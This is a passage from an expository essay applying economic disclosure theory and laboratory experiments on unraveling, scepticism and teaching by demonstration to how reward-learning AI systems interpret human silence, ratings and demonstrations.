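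The general version fits feedback well because an AI rarely knows how much trouble someone had responding. Suppose giving feedback has no cost for half of people and a cost of 0.2 for the other half. The average cost is still 0.1, but the threshold for speaking up is now about 0.14 for the first group and 0.34 for the second. Someone at 0.3 may stay silent because they find the controls awkward, while someone at 0.2 who finds them easy speaks up. The share of people who stay silent rises from 20% to 24%, and silence counts less against them than it did when everyone had a cost of 0.1.

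Bertomeu and colleagues tested their model on forecasts of company earnings. Many of the forecasts that managers chose to publish contained bad news, which shouldn't happen in the classical models. The estimated costs were high on average and varied widely. There are no comparable estimates for people giving feedback to an AI, but the effort involved probably varies from person to person.

Higher disclosure costs may not even lead to more silence. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) studies a receiver who reads disclosures with some error. The error helps the weakest of the senders who reveal, because the receiver partly mistakes them for better ones. Everyone reveals when the cost is small. When it is larger, there are two equilibria with partial disclosure, and raising the cost increases disclosure in the one where more senders reveal. Reward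 learners also read signals with error, so a similar effect is possible for feedback, but only where people can't fake the signal.

### What "assume the worst" means for a preference

All sellers want buyers to think their product is better, so the most damaging thing a buyer can assume about any seller is that its product is the worst. Preferences can't be ranked from worst to best in this way. A person who likes spicy food is not a better type than one who likes mild food, and whether either would gain by hiding their taste depends on what the AI would do if it knew.

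Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, extend Milgrom's result to cases where the sender's preferred response depends on their type. Mathis builds on their work and defines scepticism in a way that applies to preferences. A sceptical receiver responds to a message, or to silence, with an assumption that leaves no one who could have sent it better off, by their own standards, than if the receiver had known the truth about them.

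Consider the recommender that chooses how much news to show. The sceptical reading of silence depends on how its choices differ from what people want:

| If the recommender knew a person's taste, it would show | People would gain by seeming | Sceptical reading of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as much news as they want | No different from what they are | Any, since nobody gains from a mistake |
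| Too much news to everyone | Less keen on news | The keenest type |
| Too little news to everyone | Keener on news | The least keen type |
| Too little to fans and too much to people who dislike news | More extreme | A moderate who gets exactly what they want |
| Too much to fans and too little to people who dislike news | More moderate | One of the two extremes |

Mathis gives a medical example of the fourth case. A doctor diagnoses a patient, who then decides how much surgery to authorise. Both agree that sicker patients need more, but a fairly healthy patient wants more surgery than the doctor does, and a very ill patient wants less. If the doctor won't give a clear diagnosis, the patient should assume their condition is middling. The doctor then has a reason to speak up in either case, to prevent unnecessary surgery on a healthy patient or to get enough surgery authorised for a very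 ill one.

The last row describes a recommender that overreacts, like the one that answered a single click with many cat videos. If a recommender overreacts enough, scepticism may be impossible. An app might, for example, suggest meals similar to those people already eat. If one person eats only salad but wants ideas for desserts, and another eats only desserts but wants ideas for salads, each would prefer the app to mistake them for the other. Whatever the app assumes about people who won't say what they eat, at least one of the two will prefer to stay silent. Mathis reports a theorem by Giovannoni and Seidmann that when senders can prove anything true about themselves, full revelation is possible only if no two types would each prefer to be mistaken for the other.

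The sceptical assumption can also differ from the cautious one. Suppose the robot approaching lava doesn't know how much the person minds lava. The cautious assumption is that they mind a lot. If the robot is generally slower and more careful than people would like, they gain by seeming relaxed about lava, so the sceptical assumption is also that they mind a lot. But if its manufacturer has made it more reckless than anyone wants, to speed up deliveries, people gain by seeming more afraid of lava than they are. The sceptical assumption after silence is then that they don't mind lava at all. This would give people a strong reason to speak up, but if someone was silent because they weren't looking, the robot could end up in the lava.

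### A sceptical receiver, and people who know it

The pressure to reveal disappears if the receiver isn't sceptical of silence. If the receiver in the example always guesses 3 after silence, types 4 and 5 still reveal, but types 1 and 2 prefer to stay silent. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested a version of the game in the laboratory and found that receivers were often not sceptical enough.

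Unlike those receivers, an AI can be as sceptical as its designers make it. Most reward learners are not sceptical, because they use signal-only readings or learn nothing from silence. Milgrom describes an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores everything the salesman says, so the salesman says nothing useful. He dismisses it as unnatural, since a sensible buyer who received precise information would use it. This objection is weaker for an AI, because a programmer could easily write software that ignores an entire kind of evidence. Being able to fix a rule in advance can also be useful.

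People also have to know that the AI is sceptical. Suppose the receiver guesses 1 after silence, but senders expect a guess of 3. Types 1 and 2 will stay silent, and type 2 will earn 1 instead of the 2 they would have earned by disclosing. The receiver's guess will also be too low, because the average type among the silent is 1.5. Scepticism that people don't know about makes the AI less accurate without making anyone disclose more.

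Extreme scepticism is particularly risky for a program that uses Bayes' rule. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) studies equilibria in which players attribute any unexpected behaviour to a single type of person. A reward learner that did this after a silence would give one reward function a probability of 1 and all the others a probability of 0. Bayes' rule updates probabilities by multiplying them, so a reward function at 0 would stay there however much feedback the person gave afterwards, even if they had been silent only because the phone rang.

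### Stops, ratings, demonstrations and silence

Anyone can press a stop button, so a stop command is not verifiable evidence of a preference. But stopping the robot sacrifices the task, which is a smaller loss for someone who hated what it was doing than for someone who barely minded. This makes a stop command similar to what economists call signalling. In Milgrom's example, which comes from Michael Spence, talented workers get more education than others to show employers that they are talented. The sacrifice deters bluffing only if it is large compared with the benefit. If a stop loses one delivery but changes how the robot makes the next thousand, it is close to cheap talk.

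Disclosure theory assumes that the person has something to reveal and can reveal it easily. These assumptions are most plausible for a supervisor who is watching closely with a hand on the switch. How careful the robot already is determines whether everyone wants to seem more or less bothered than they are.

Ratings are cheap talk, and they usually take little effort. An annotator who has to compare two answers can't easily stay silent, so the AI at least knows that they had the chance to form a view, though not that they formed one. Since nobody can verify a rating, its value as evidence depends mainly on whether the person could gain by misleading the AI. If they could, unraveling offers no protection, because they could respond to a threat to treat a missing rating as bad news by sending a false one.

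Demonstrations of skill fit the theory most closely. A company might pay contractors according to how well they perform a task for a robot to copy. Each contractor wants to look as skilled as possible but can't fake a performance beyond their ability. A contractor who records twenty attempts but can submit only three will send the best three. Milgrom analyses a salesman in the same position, and in his equilibrium the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. The company should assume the same about the other seventeen attempts.

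The same evidence is useless if the contractors want to look less skilled, perhaps because they worry that the robot will replace them. Mathis shows that unraveling requires people who want to seem higher to be able to prove that they are at least as high as they are, and people who want to seem lower to be able to prove that they are at least as low. A fast lap proves that someone can drive at least that fast, but no lap can prove that they can't drive faster. Slow drivers therefore can't distinguish themselves from fast drivers who are holding back, so the unraveling never starts. Demonstrations also take time and effort, so even the keenest contractor has an innocent reason not to provide one.

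Silence should therefore count heavily against someone only when the AI knows that they noticed what it was doing, could easily have proved something about it, and would have gained by doing so. An attentive contractor with a recording to submit might meet these conditions, but most people who use a recommender or a household robot would not. If only one user in ten had anything to reveal, then even with every other premise met, silence would lower the best guess under Dye's formula only from 0.5 to 0.49.

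## What experiments on disclosure found

In a real market it is hard to tell why someone stayed silent. A restaurant owner who doesn't post a hygiene grade may be hiding a bad one, or may not have got round to it. Laboratory experiments remove most of this doubt because researchers can give every sender something to reveal, let them reveal it for free, prevent them from lying and explain all of this to the receiver. If some senders still hide good information, the most likely reason is that people don't reason about silence as the theory assumes.

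### The secret-number game

Jin and colleagues turned the example with types 1 to 5 into a game played for money. In each round, a computer randomly paired a sender with a receiver, drew a number from 1 to 5 and showed it only to the sender, who could report it or skip. If the sender reported, the receiver saw the true number. If the sender skipped, the receiver saw a blank and knew the sender had chosen to skip. The receiver then guessed the number to the nearest half.

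The receiver earned 110 − 20 · |secret number − guess|^1.4 points, and the sender earned 110 − 20 · (5 − guess)^1.4. A correct guess earned the receiver 110 points, and a guess off by two earned 57. The sender's score depended only on the guess and was 110 points for a 5, 57 for a 3, 17 for a 2 and −29 for a 1. Players saw these amounts in a table, so they didn't need the formulas.

At Harvard Business School, 324 people played 45 rounds each and earned $26.60 on average. The researchers ran three versions. In the first, 114 people kept the same role throughout and never saw the results of a round. In the second, 120 people changed roles at random and also never saw results. In the third, 90 people changed roles and saw the secret number, the guess and their own earnings after each round.

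| | Same role, no results | Changing roles, no results | Changing roles, with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |

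In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should report it. Nearly all senders with a 4 or 5 did, as did most with a 3, so the unraveling began as predicted, but it stalled at 2. The senders' silence was reasonable, because a sender with a 2 has no reason to report when receivers respond to silence with an average guess above 2.

Senders also seem to have known the average guess after silence. When the researchers asked players about it after the last round, people who had been senders in the two versions without results answered 2.27 and 2.14 on average, very close to the truth. More than 85% of senders' decisions were consistent with their own answers, with senders reporting numbers above their answer and hiding numbers below it.

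The result held in several variations. Jin and colleagues ran the game with another 212 people at New York University, where receivers overestimated the secret number by 0.45, about the same as at Harvard. Another version used secret numbers from 1 to 10, and 84 people guessed 3.4 on average after silence, when the true average was 2.6. Higher stakes made little difference. When 57 receivers made one more guess for ten times the usual pay, they lost about 9% of what the best guess would have earned, compared with about 10% before.

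### Why receivers guessed too high

Receivers might have guessed too high because they were confused or felt sorry for senders with low numbers. Jin and colleagues could estimate how common this was because some receivers guessed wrongly even when the number was on the screen. Depending on the version, confusion explained about 5–11% of these guesses and generosity about 4%, together far too few to account for the guesses after silence.

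The estimates fitted much better once the researchers allowed for naivety. A fully naive receiver treats silence as if every number were still equally likely, and so guesses 3. Most people's estimated naivety was close to one extreme or the other, so the average guess of about 2.2 mixes people who took the sender's decision into account with people who largely ignored it.

There is evidence that naive guesses come both from wrong beliefs about senders and from a failure to use correct ones. Receivers underestimated how often senders reported middling numbers. In the version with changing roles and no results, they thought senders had reported 28% of the 2s, when the true figure was 43%. Someone who makes this mistake will expect more 2s among senders who stayed silent than there are.

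But in a 2015 version of the paper, Jin and colleagues put more weight on the failure to use beliefs. The median answers from the same 120 people were that senders had reported 3.5% of the 1s, 20% of the 2s, 50% of the 3s, 95% of the 4s and all of the 5s. By Bayes' rule, those answers imply an average hidden number of about 1.84, which is almost exactly right, but the same people's guesses averaged 2.28. Their errors about senders largely cancelled out, so they would have done well by acting on their beliefs.

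A small follow-up test supports this. The researchers asked 38 players to guess a number from a round when they had been the sender and stayed silent. These players presumably knew their own habits, but they still guessed too high, by 0.34 on average.

### What feedback changed

Receivers who saw the results of each round largely stopped guessing too high after silence. Their average guess after silence fell from 2.19 in the first 15 rounds to 1.50 in the last 15, when the true average was 1.46. Receivers who learned that they had guessed too high tended to lower their next guess. Receivers who did not see results were still guessing 0.4 to 0.6 too high at the end.

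Jin and colleagues reported in 2015 that, in a separate group of 34 people who saw results, senders responded by reporting 85% of the 2s in the last ten rounds, and 82% of the guesses after silence were 1. This is close to full unraveling. In their published article (2021), they therefore limit their conclusion to play without repeated feedback, where many receivers were not sceptical enough.

Summary statistics were a poor substitute for seeing results. After the 45 rounds, the researchers showed players how often senders in their session had reported and hidden each number, which is enough to work out the right guess. The 2015 version of the paper reported that this improved guesses, but the later analysis by Jin and colleagues found no clear effect. Among players who had not seen results, the average guess was 2.13 in the five rounds before they received this information and 2.17 in the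 five rounds after.

What people learn in one game may not carry over to another. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Schipper in which players had trouble applying what they had learned when the number of possible types changed.

A reward learner could in principle also learn from results how to interpret silence, but it would need data on what silent people wanted, which they seldom provide. Loftin and colleagues' dog-training program avoided this problem by using moves that the trainer had judged on other occasions. A recommender can't do the same for a kind of film that its users never rate.

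### Reasoning several steps ahead

Unraveling demands more thought from lower types than from the best type. The best type only has to notice that silence would group it with everyone else. A lower type has to predict that the types above it will reveal because they have made similar predictions about the types above them.

Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015), in *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling*, tested voluntary disclosure with workers who could pay to reveal their productivity to an employer. According to Benndorf's doctoral thesis, *Privacy and Economics*, which includes the same experiment, 204 people took part in groups of six for 15 rounds. In each round, each group member received a different productivity and decided whether to reveal it for 100 points. Those who revealed it earned their productivity minus 100 points. Those who didn't earned the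 average productivity of everyone in the group who had stayed silent.

The experiment used three sets of productivities. In the most demanding set, the six workers' productivities were 200, 448, 510, 551, 582 and 607. If nobody reveals, everyone earns the average, 483. The best worker earns more by revealing, keeping 507 points after the 100-point cost. The second-best would keep 482, one point less than the average, and so should reveal only if the best worker does too, which lowers the average of the rest to 458. Likewise, each worker down to the one with 448 should reveal only if everyone above does.

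| Productivity | Earnings from revealing | Steps of reasoning needed | Revealed (neutral wording) | Revealed (health wording) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 607 | 507 | 1 | 96% | 85% |
| 582 | 482 | 2 | 91% | 81% |
| 551 | 451 | 3 | 78% | 65% |
| 510 | 410 | 4 | 71% | 44% |
| 448 | 348 | 5 | 35% | 32% |
| 200 | 100 | 1 (to stay silent) | 0% | 10% |

Workers revealed less often the more steps they needed. In another set of productivities, where only the best worker should have revealed, behaviour was close to the prediction. Across all three sets, people revealed 41% of the time with neutral wording, compared with the predicted 50%. Almost all the errors were failures to reveal. With neutral wording, workers who should have revealed stayed silent 21% of the time, while those who should have stayed silent revealed only 4% of the time.

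Benndorf attributes this pattern mainly to people thinking only a few steps ahead. Some workers could still have gained by staying silent. At the rates in the neutral column, and if the workers' choices were independent, someone with a productivity of 448 would have earned about 365 points on average by staying silent but only 348 by revealing, because enough of the more productive workers also stayed silent. One person's failure to think ahead can therefore give someone else a good reason to withhold.

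Unraveling is easier when revealing is free and the situation keeps repeating. Benndorf describes a 1989 auction experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, in which sellers could reveal the quality of their goods for free. The set-up was the same in every round, and over several rounds the players learned to unravel fully. In his own later experiment, Benndorf reduced the cost of revealing to almost nothing, and people revealed far more often, as the theory predicts.

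### Privacy as a reason for silence

The last two columns of the table differ only in wording. In the neutral version, workers chose whether to reveal "a number". In the other, the number was described as their state of health, and they revealed it by buying a health certificate. The share of workers who stayed silent when they should have revealed rose from 21% in the neutral version to 34% in the health version, even though the health was imaginary. Benndorf concludes that people value privacy somewhat for its own sake.

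The thesis also includes an experiment with real personal data. Participants could sell their contact details or the contents of their Facebook pages to a large telecommunications company for marketing. Most were willing, and asked for about €15 for contact details and €21 for Facebook data. But between 10% and 20% refused to sell at all.

Some people will therefore withhold information even when they would gain by revealing it. If a reward learner treats silence on a sensitive subject such as health as a sign of something unfavourable, it will misjudge these people. It may misjudge them more often when the question sounds more personal, even if the answer would be used the same way.

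### Silence in real markets

Voluntary disclosure is also incomplete outside the laboratory. Jin and colleagues list restaurants that posted hygiene grades only when the law required it, universities that publicised only the rankings they did well in, and grocery products that carried no nutritional information until it became compulsory.

Film studios normally show films to critics before release, so viewers can notice when a studio doesn't. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied films released without these screenings, known as "cold openings". According to Jin and colleagues' summary of the study, studios tended to withhold their worse films, and audiences didn't fully realise that a film without early reviews was likely to be worse. This resembles the result of the secret-number game. Film-goers find out how good a film is soon after buying a ticket, but each cold opening is a different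 film, and they may not connect their disappointment with the missing reviews.

Buyers do sometimes treat a seller's silence as a bad sign. Benndorf cites a study by Lewis (2011), which found that used cars sold for less in online auctions when the seller left out photographs and details of flaws such as rust and scratches. A buyer about to spend thousands on a car has an obvious reason to wonder why there are no photographs.

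Field cases are weaker evidence than experiments about how people reason, because the other premises of unraveling may fail at the same time. A seller who posts no photographs may not own a decent camera, and a restaurant owner may think that customers don't read hygiene grades. Still, the cases suggest that under-scepticism also occurs outside artificial games with secret numbers.

### Holding silence against the person

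Players can also guess low to punish a sender for staying silent. Jin and colleagues looked for this by asking 26 players to guess a hidden number from an earlier round, this time without the guess affecting the sender's pay. If sympathy for senders had been pushing guesses up, guesses should have fallen, but they rose by 0.2 on average. In such a small group that increase could easily be chance, but in the 2015 version Jin and colleagues note that four of the 26 changed their guess from 1 to 3.

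Those four may never have thought that the hidden number was low. Perhaps they guessed 1 earlier to punish the sender for staying silent. In that case their guesses looked sceptical although their beliefs were naive. Punishment is easy to mistake for scepticism, because a receiver can think badly of a sender for hiding information and still underestimate how bad that information is.

This matters when people carry their expectations from one audience to another. Someone may answer a friend's question because refusing would seem rude, but feel no such pressure from a recommender. Even if an AI draws the same conclusion from silence as the friend would, it might get less feedback.

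Human receivers don't always reward openness, either. Benndorf repeated the labour-market experiment with people as the employers, bidding against each other for workers. They bid less competitively for workers who had revealed their productivity, so revealing it was less profitable than it should have been. Less productive workers revealed it less often than when the employer was a computer, and more productive workers revealed it more often.

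Players in the experiments above could only reveal the truth or say nothing, but people giving ratings can usually fake them. Jin and colleagues mention an experiment by Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz (2009) in which senders could tell the truth, lie or pay to stay silent, and some paid. For people like this, silence is a way to avoid lying, and an AI that penalises silence removes that option.

### When the receiver is a program

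The computerised employer in the experiment by Benndorf and colleagues is a rare example of a receiver that is never naive, because it paid silent workers exactly what they were worth on average. The instructions explained this to everyone, yet people still revealed too little. Unraveling therefore isn't guaranteed even when an AI interprets silence accurately and everybody knows how it works, because people may not think enough steps ahead or may simply want privacy. The employer also had an advantage over any reward learner, because it had access to the productivity of every worker who stayed silent.

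Designers could instead make the program assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. If the employer had paid every silent worker 200 points, the worker with 448 would have needed only to compare 200 with 348, without predicting what anyone else would do. This would reduce the problem from five steps of reasoning to one.

Assuming the worst would also have lost receivers few points in the secret-number game. Jin and colleagues calculated that, at the reporting rates in New York, the best guess after silence would have earned a receiver 98.5 points on average. Always guessing 1 would have earned 1.8 points less, and always guessing 3 would have earned 25.8 less. A receiver who was unsure how sceptical to be should therefore have leaned towards too much scepticism.

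That advice depends on silent senders having mostly low numbers. If they had instead been silent for reasons unrelated to their number, such as distraction, always guessing 3 would have earned an average of 81 points under the same payoffs, and always guessing 1 only 49. Much of the silence that reward learners encounter is probably of this kind, so a rule that would have lost almost no points in the laboratory could lead to serious mistakes in someone's kitchen.

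Scepticism also makes people disclose more only if they expect it. Without feedback, senders in the secret-number game expected receivers to guess a little over 2 after silence. Experience might correct this expectation. When players saw results, receivers became more sceptical, and players' estimates of the average guess after silence were lower, at 1.62. But those players saw each guess as soon as the receiver made it, whereas someone who ignores a recommender's questions may never find out what it inferred from their silence.

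Telling people that a machine is acting strategically may not be enough for them to work out what its strategy implies. In the 2015 version of their paper, Jin and colleagues had 34 receivers play against a computerised sender. They told the receivers that it would report whenever this maximised its earnings, given how the other players had been guessing. The receivers' typical guess after silence fell by only 0.10, which could have been chance. The receivers were interpreting a machine's silence, but people deciding whether to stay silent themselves probably face a similar difficulty, because they too must work out what a strategy implies. A plain statement of the consequence, such as "if you don't answer, the app will assume that you have no allergies", would spare people that work.

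## When the person wants the AI to learn: teaching and literal reading

In the disclosure experiments, senders with low numbers earned more when receivers guessed too high. People who train a household robot usually benefit from accurate guesses, because they have to live with the robot's mistakes. They may still choose signals for their effect on the robot, but they do it to teach.

Designers then have to decide whether the robot should use a literal reading of those signals, which assumes that people act to get the task done, or a pedagogic reading, which assumes that they choose their signals to teach. Some people do the first and others do the second, so either assumption will sometimes be wrong.

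### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function, so the robot has to infer it from what the person does. Both get more reward once the robot knows what the person wants, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn without being told to.

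In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A literal robot would then infer that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. But if the person made one of each, the robot would infer that θ is exactly 0.5 and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person should therefore give up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later.

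Making two staples yields a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each yields 51. One of each is the better demonstration when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, but the literal robot expects that demonstration only when θ is exactly 0.5. For any other θ in that range, the person's best demonstration leaves the robot with a slightly false belief about θ but still gets the person what they want.

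Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well, even if those demonstrations earn somewhat less reward. In simulations with 500 reward functions, a literal learner did better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after expert ones. The learner was easiest to teach when its model of the person included a moderate amount of error. If the model includes no error, the learner has trouble distinguishing reward functions that share the same best route, and if the model treats behaviour as random, the learner learns nothing.

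### How people teach by demonstration

Someone teaching the idea of even numbers could give the examples 2, 2 and 2, or 2, 18 and 202. Both sets are correct, but the first might suggest that "even" means "the number 2". Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, use this example to explain their model of a teacher, who chooses demonstrations that rule out the alternatives:

P(d | r) = L(r | d)^α / Σ L(r | d′)^α, where the sum runs over all the demonstrations d′.

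L(r | d) is the probability that a literal observer assigns to the true reward function r after seeing demonstration d. The teacher picks a demonstration at random if α is 0, and almost always picks the most informative one if α is very high.

In the first experiment, online workers moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. Reaching the goal revealed its location anyway, but workers who were showing a partner tended to take routes that ruled out the other goals sooner. They did so on an average of 1.82 out of 3 attempts, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach the goal.

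The second experiment used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. The researchers told every participant which colours were safe. They also told half the participants that another person would learn from watching their route and then navigate a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to the participant's own bonus.

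The teachers visited a greater variety of safe colours and often looped back over them. On average, they returned to an already visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the others. A standard learning algorithm, which assumed that everyone was only doing the task, learned the rewards better from the teachers' routes than from the others'.

The two groups earned about the same number of points on their own grids, partly because extra steps over safe tiles didn't lose them any points. People may teach less when it takes effort, such as pushing a heavy robot arm.

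### Grass or pavement

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether a literal or a pedagogic reading is safer when designers don't know if people are teaching. In their opening example, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement but not whether it may walk on grass. It watches a person choose between two equally good routes, one over pavement and one over grass.

If grass is off limits, everyone takes the pavement. If grass is fine, a literal person picks either route with equal probability, but a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Walking on grass therefore settles the question under either reading. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone take the pavement:

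- A literal robot puts the probability that grass is off limits at 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67%.
- A pedagogic robot puts it at 100%, because a teacher who was allowed on the grass would have used it.

If the person is a teacher, the literal robot is right but less confident than it could be. If the person is literal and grass is fine, the pedagogic robot will be certain of something false half the time. To compare the two mistakes, suppose the robot's penalty is the square of the difference between its probability and the truth (0 or 1). This table gives the average penalty:

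| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Teacher | 0.06 | 0 |

The pedagogic robot has both the best result and the worst.

### The theorem and its proof

Milli and Dragan prove that this ranking holds in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff. Let H₀ be a literal person, R₀ a literal robot, H₁ a teacher and R₁ a pedagogic robot. U(H, R) is the payoff that person H and robot R both receive. Then:

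U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁. This requires the pedagogic robot to have an accurate model of how teachers behave.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with a literal robot. People don't have to be good teachers, but their attempts to teach must not make things worse.
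- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀. This requires the literal robot to have an accurate model of people who are only doing the task.

A literal robot therefore does at least as well with a person who teaches as a pedagogic robot does with a literal person. Milli and Dragan take this as a reason to prefer literal robots when designers are unsure whether people will teach or act literally.

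The theorem compares the two mistakes but not how often each will happen. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot has the lower average penalty if more than 60% of people are teachers. A designer who is confident that most users are teaching could reasonably accept the risk of a worse mistake. The robot could also allow for both kinds of people, which in principle is at least as good as assuming everyone is the same.

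### The test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on the coloured-tile demonstrations from 60 people. A literal robot and a pedagogic robot each guessed from a route which of the eight reward functions was the true one. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with teachers.

But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate with the teachers, although the theorem predicts that the pedagogic robot should do at least as well. The difference was not statistically significant, so the data don't show that a literal reading is better for teachers. Still, the pedagogic robot lacked the expected advantage over the literal robot, which it did have when simulated teachers followed its model of teaching exactly.

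One possible reason is that not everyone told to teach did so. The teaching model fit better for only 70.0% of the people told to teach, while the literal model fit better for 89.7% of the others. Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest were literal. The pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

That was still better than the literal robot's accuracy in the same simulation, so literal participants can't be the whole explanation. Milli and Dragan also gave the pedagogic robot a model that mixed teaching with literal behaviour at each step. The mixed model predicted the teachers' routes far better than either model alone, but the robot's guesses did not improve. They conclude that people differed from the teaching model in other ways, which reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy more than the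 literal robot's.

The pedagogic robot might also have done better with a different model of teaching. Its settings came from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, where Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) chose them to make simulated routes look like human ones, not to make a robot guess rewards correctly. With only about 30 people in each group and one type of grid, it is hard to know how far the result applies elsewhere.

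A literal reading, too, can fail when people behave unexpectedly. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes simulated people who look only a few steps ahead. They head for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away, but a learner using the Boltzmann model concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good or better. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) proves that even a small error in the model of the person can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. It also identifies conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

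### Why better predictions can lead to worse inferences

The pedagogic robot's model predicted the teachers' routes better than the literal model did, but it was no better at inferring rewards. A model can be better at predicting what a person will do given a reward, yet worse at inferring the reward from what the person did.

Milli and Dragan prove this with an example that has two possible rewards, A and B, three possible demonstrations, x, y and z, and nine observations. The two models differ only in what they expect when B is true:

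| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times seen when A was true | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times seen when B was true | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models' probabilities if A is true | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| First model's probabilities if B is true | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second model's probabilities if B is true | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A model's score is the product of the probabilities it gave to the nine demonstrations. The first model scores (2/3)⁶ · (1/3)³ and the second scores (2/3)⁴ · (1/3)⁵, so the first score is four times as high.

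Each model's score is the product of the probabilities it gives to the true rewards, found by applying Bayes' rule to each demonstration, starting from even odds between A and B. Both models correctly treat x as proof of A and z as proof of B, so only the three cases of y affect the comparison. Under the first model, y is equally likely with either reward, and the score is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Under the second, y is twice as likely with B, and the score is 1/3 · 2/3 · 2/3 = 4/27, or about 0.148, so the second model infers better. The paper prints the second score as (1/3)(2/3)³, about 0.099, which would contradict the claim, but the exponent should be 2.

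The first model predicted better because it assigned z a high probability. This didn't improve its inferences, because z already proved B under both models. Similarly, a model of teaching might predict more accurately how much people will wander around a grid without inferring any better which tiles they consider safe.

The example also depends on the starting odds. B was true in six of the nine cases, but both models started with A and B equally likely. If they had started at two to one in favour of B, the first model would have scored 4/27 (about 0.148) and the second only 16/125 (0.128). The second model's mistake about B happened to compensate for the wrong odds. This can't have happened in the tile experiment, where every participant demonstrated all eight reward functions once, so the robots were correct to start with equal odds. The example shows that a better predictor can be worse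 at inference, but it doesn't explain why the pedagogic robot was.

### Human observers

People seem to handle such demonstrations better than the robot did. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, showed the same tile demonstrations to new participants and asked which colours were safe. They told some participants that the demonstrator was trying to show them the answer, and told the others nothing about the demonstrator's intentions.

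Observers' odds of judging correctly were about 1.5 times as high when they watched someone teaching rather than someone only doing the task. Telling observers that the demonstrator was teaching multiplied the odds by about 1.14. This instruction was false for half of the demonstrations, but its effect did not differ significantly between true and false cases.

This is some evidence against the view that a pedagogic reading is fragile. If observers had followed the pedagogic robot's formula, the false instruction should have made them worse at judging people who weren't teaching. Perhaps the instruction only made them pay closer attention, or perhaps they considered the demonstrator's intentions without treating every missing signal as proof. Either way, the robot's poor results may have come more from its particular formula than from the assumption that people teach.

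### When a literal robot is impossible to steer

The argument for a pedagogic reading is that a robot can do more for people who teach it if it knows they are teaching. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) computed solutions to assistance games in which the simulated person taught, the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching, and the person got a higher reward.

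*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) argues that a literal reading can also take control away from people. In its example, a person and a robot build a shape together. Two blocks are already in place, and each adds one more, starting with the person. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

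Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of 20%. The person wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the tall shape would have done the same half the time, so a literal robot raises the probability only to 33%. It then puts its own block on top, completing the tall shape. If the person had started on top, the robot would have put its block at the side, again completing the tall shape. When the initial probability is below one third, the person cannot get the wide shape, however rational the robot assumes them to be.

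A pedagogic robot avoids this problem. It interprets a block placed at the side as a request for the wide shape, because a teacher who wanted the tall shape would have started on top.

This result is compatible with the theorem. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape. The literal robot will then build the wrong shape for 20% of people, whether they teach or not. The pedagogic robot will make no mistakes with teachers, but it will build the wrong shape for 40% of literal people if those who want the tall shape choose randomly between the side and the top. The pedagogic robot is therefore better if more than half of people teach.

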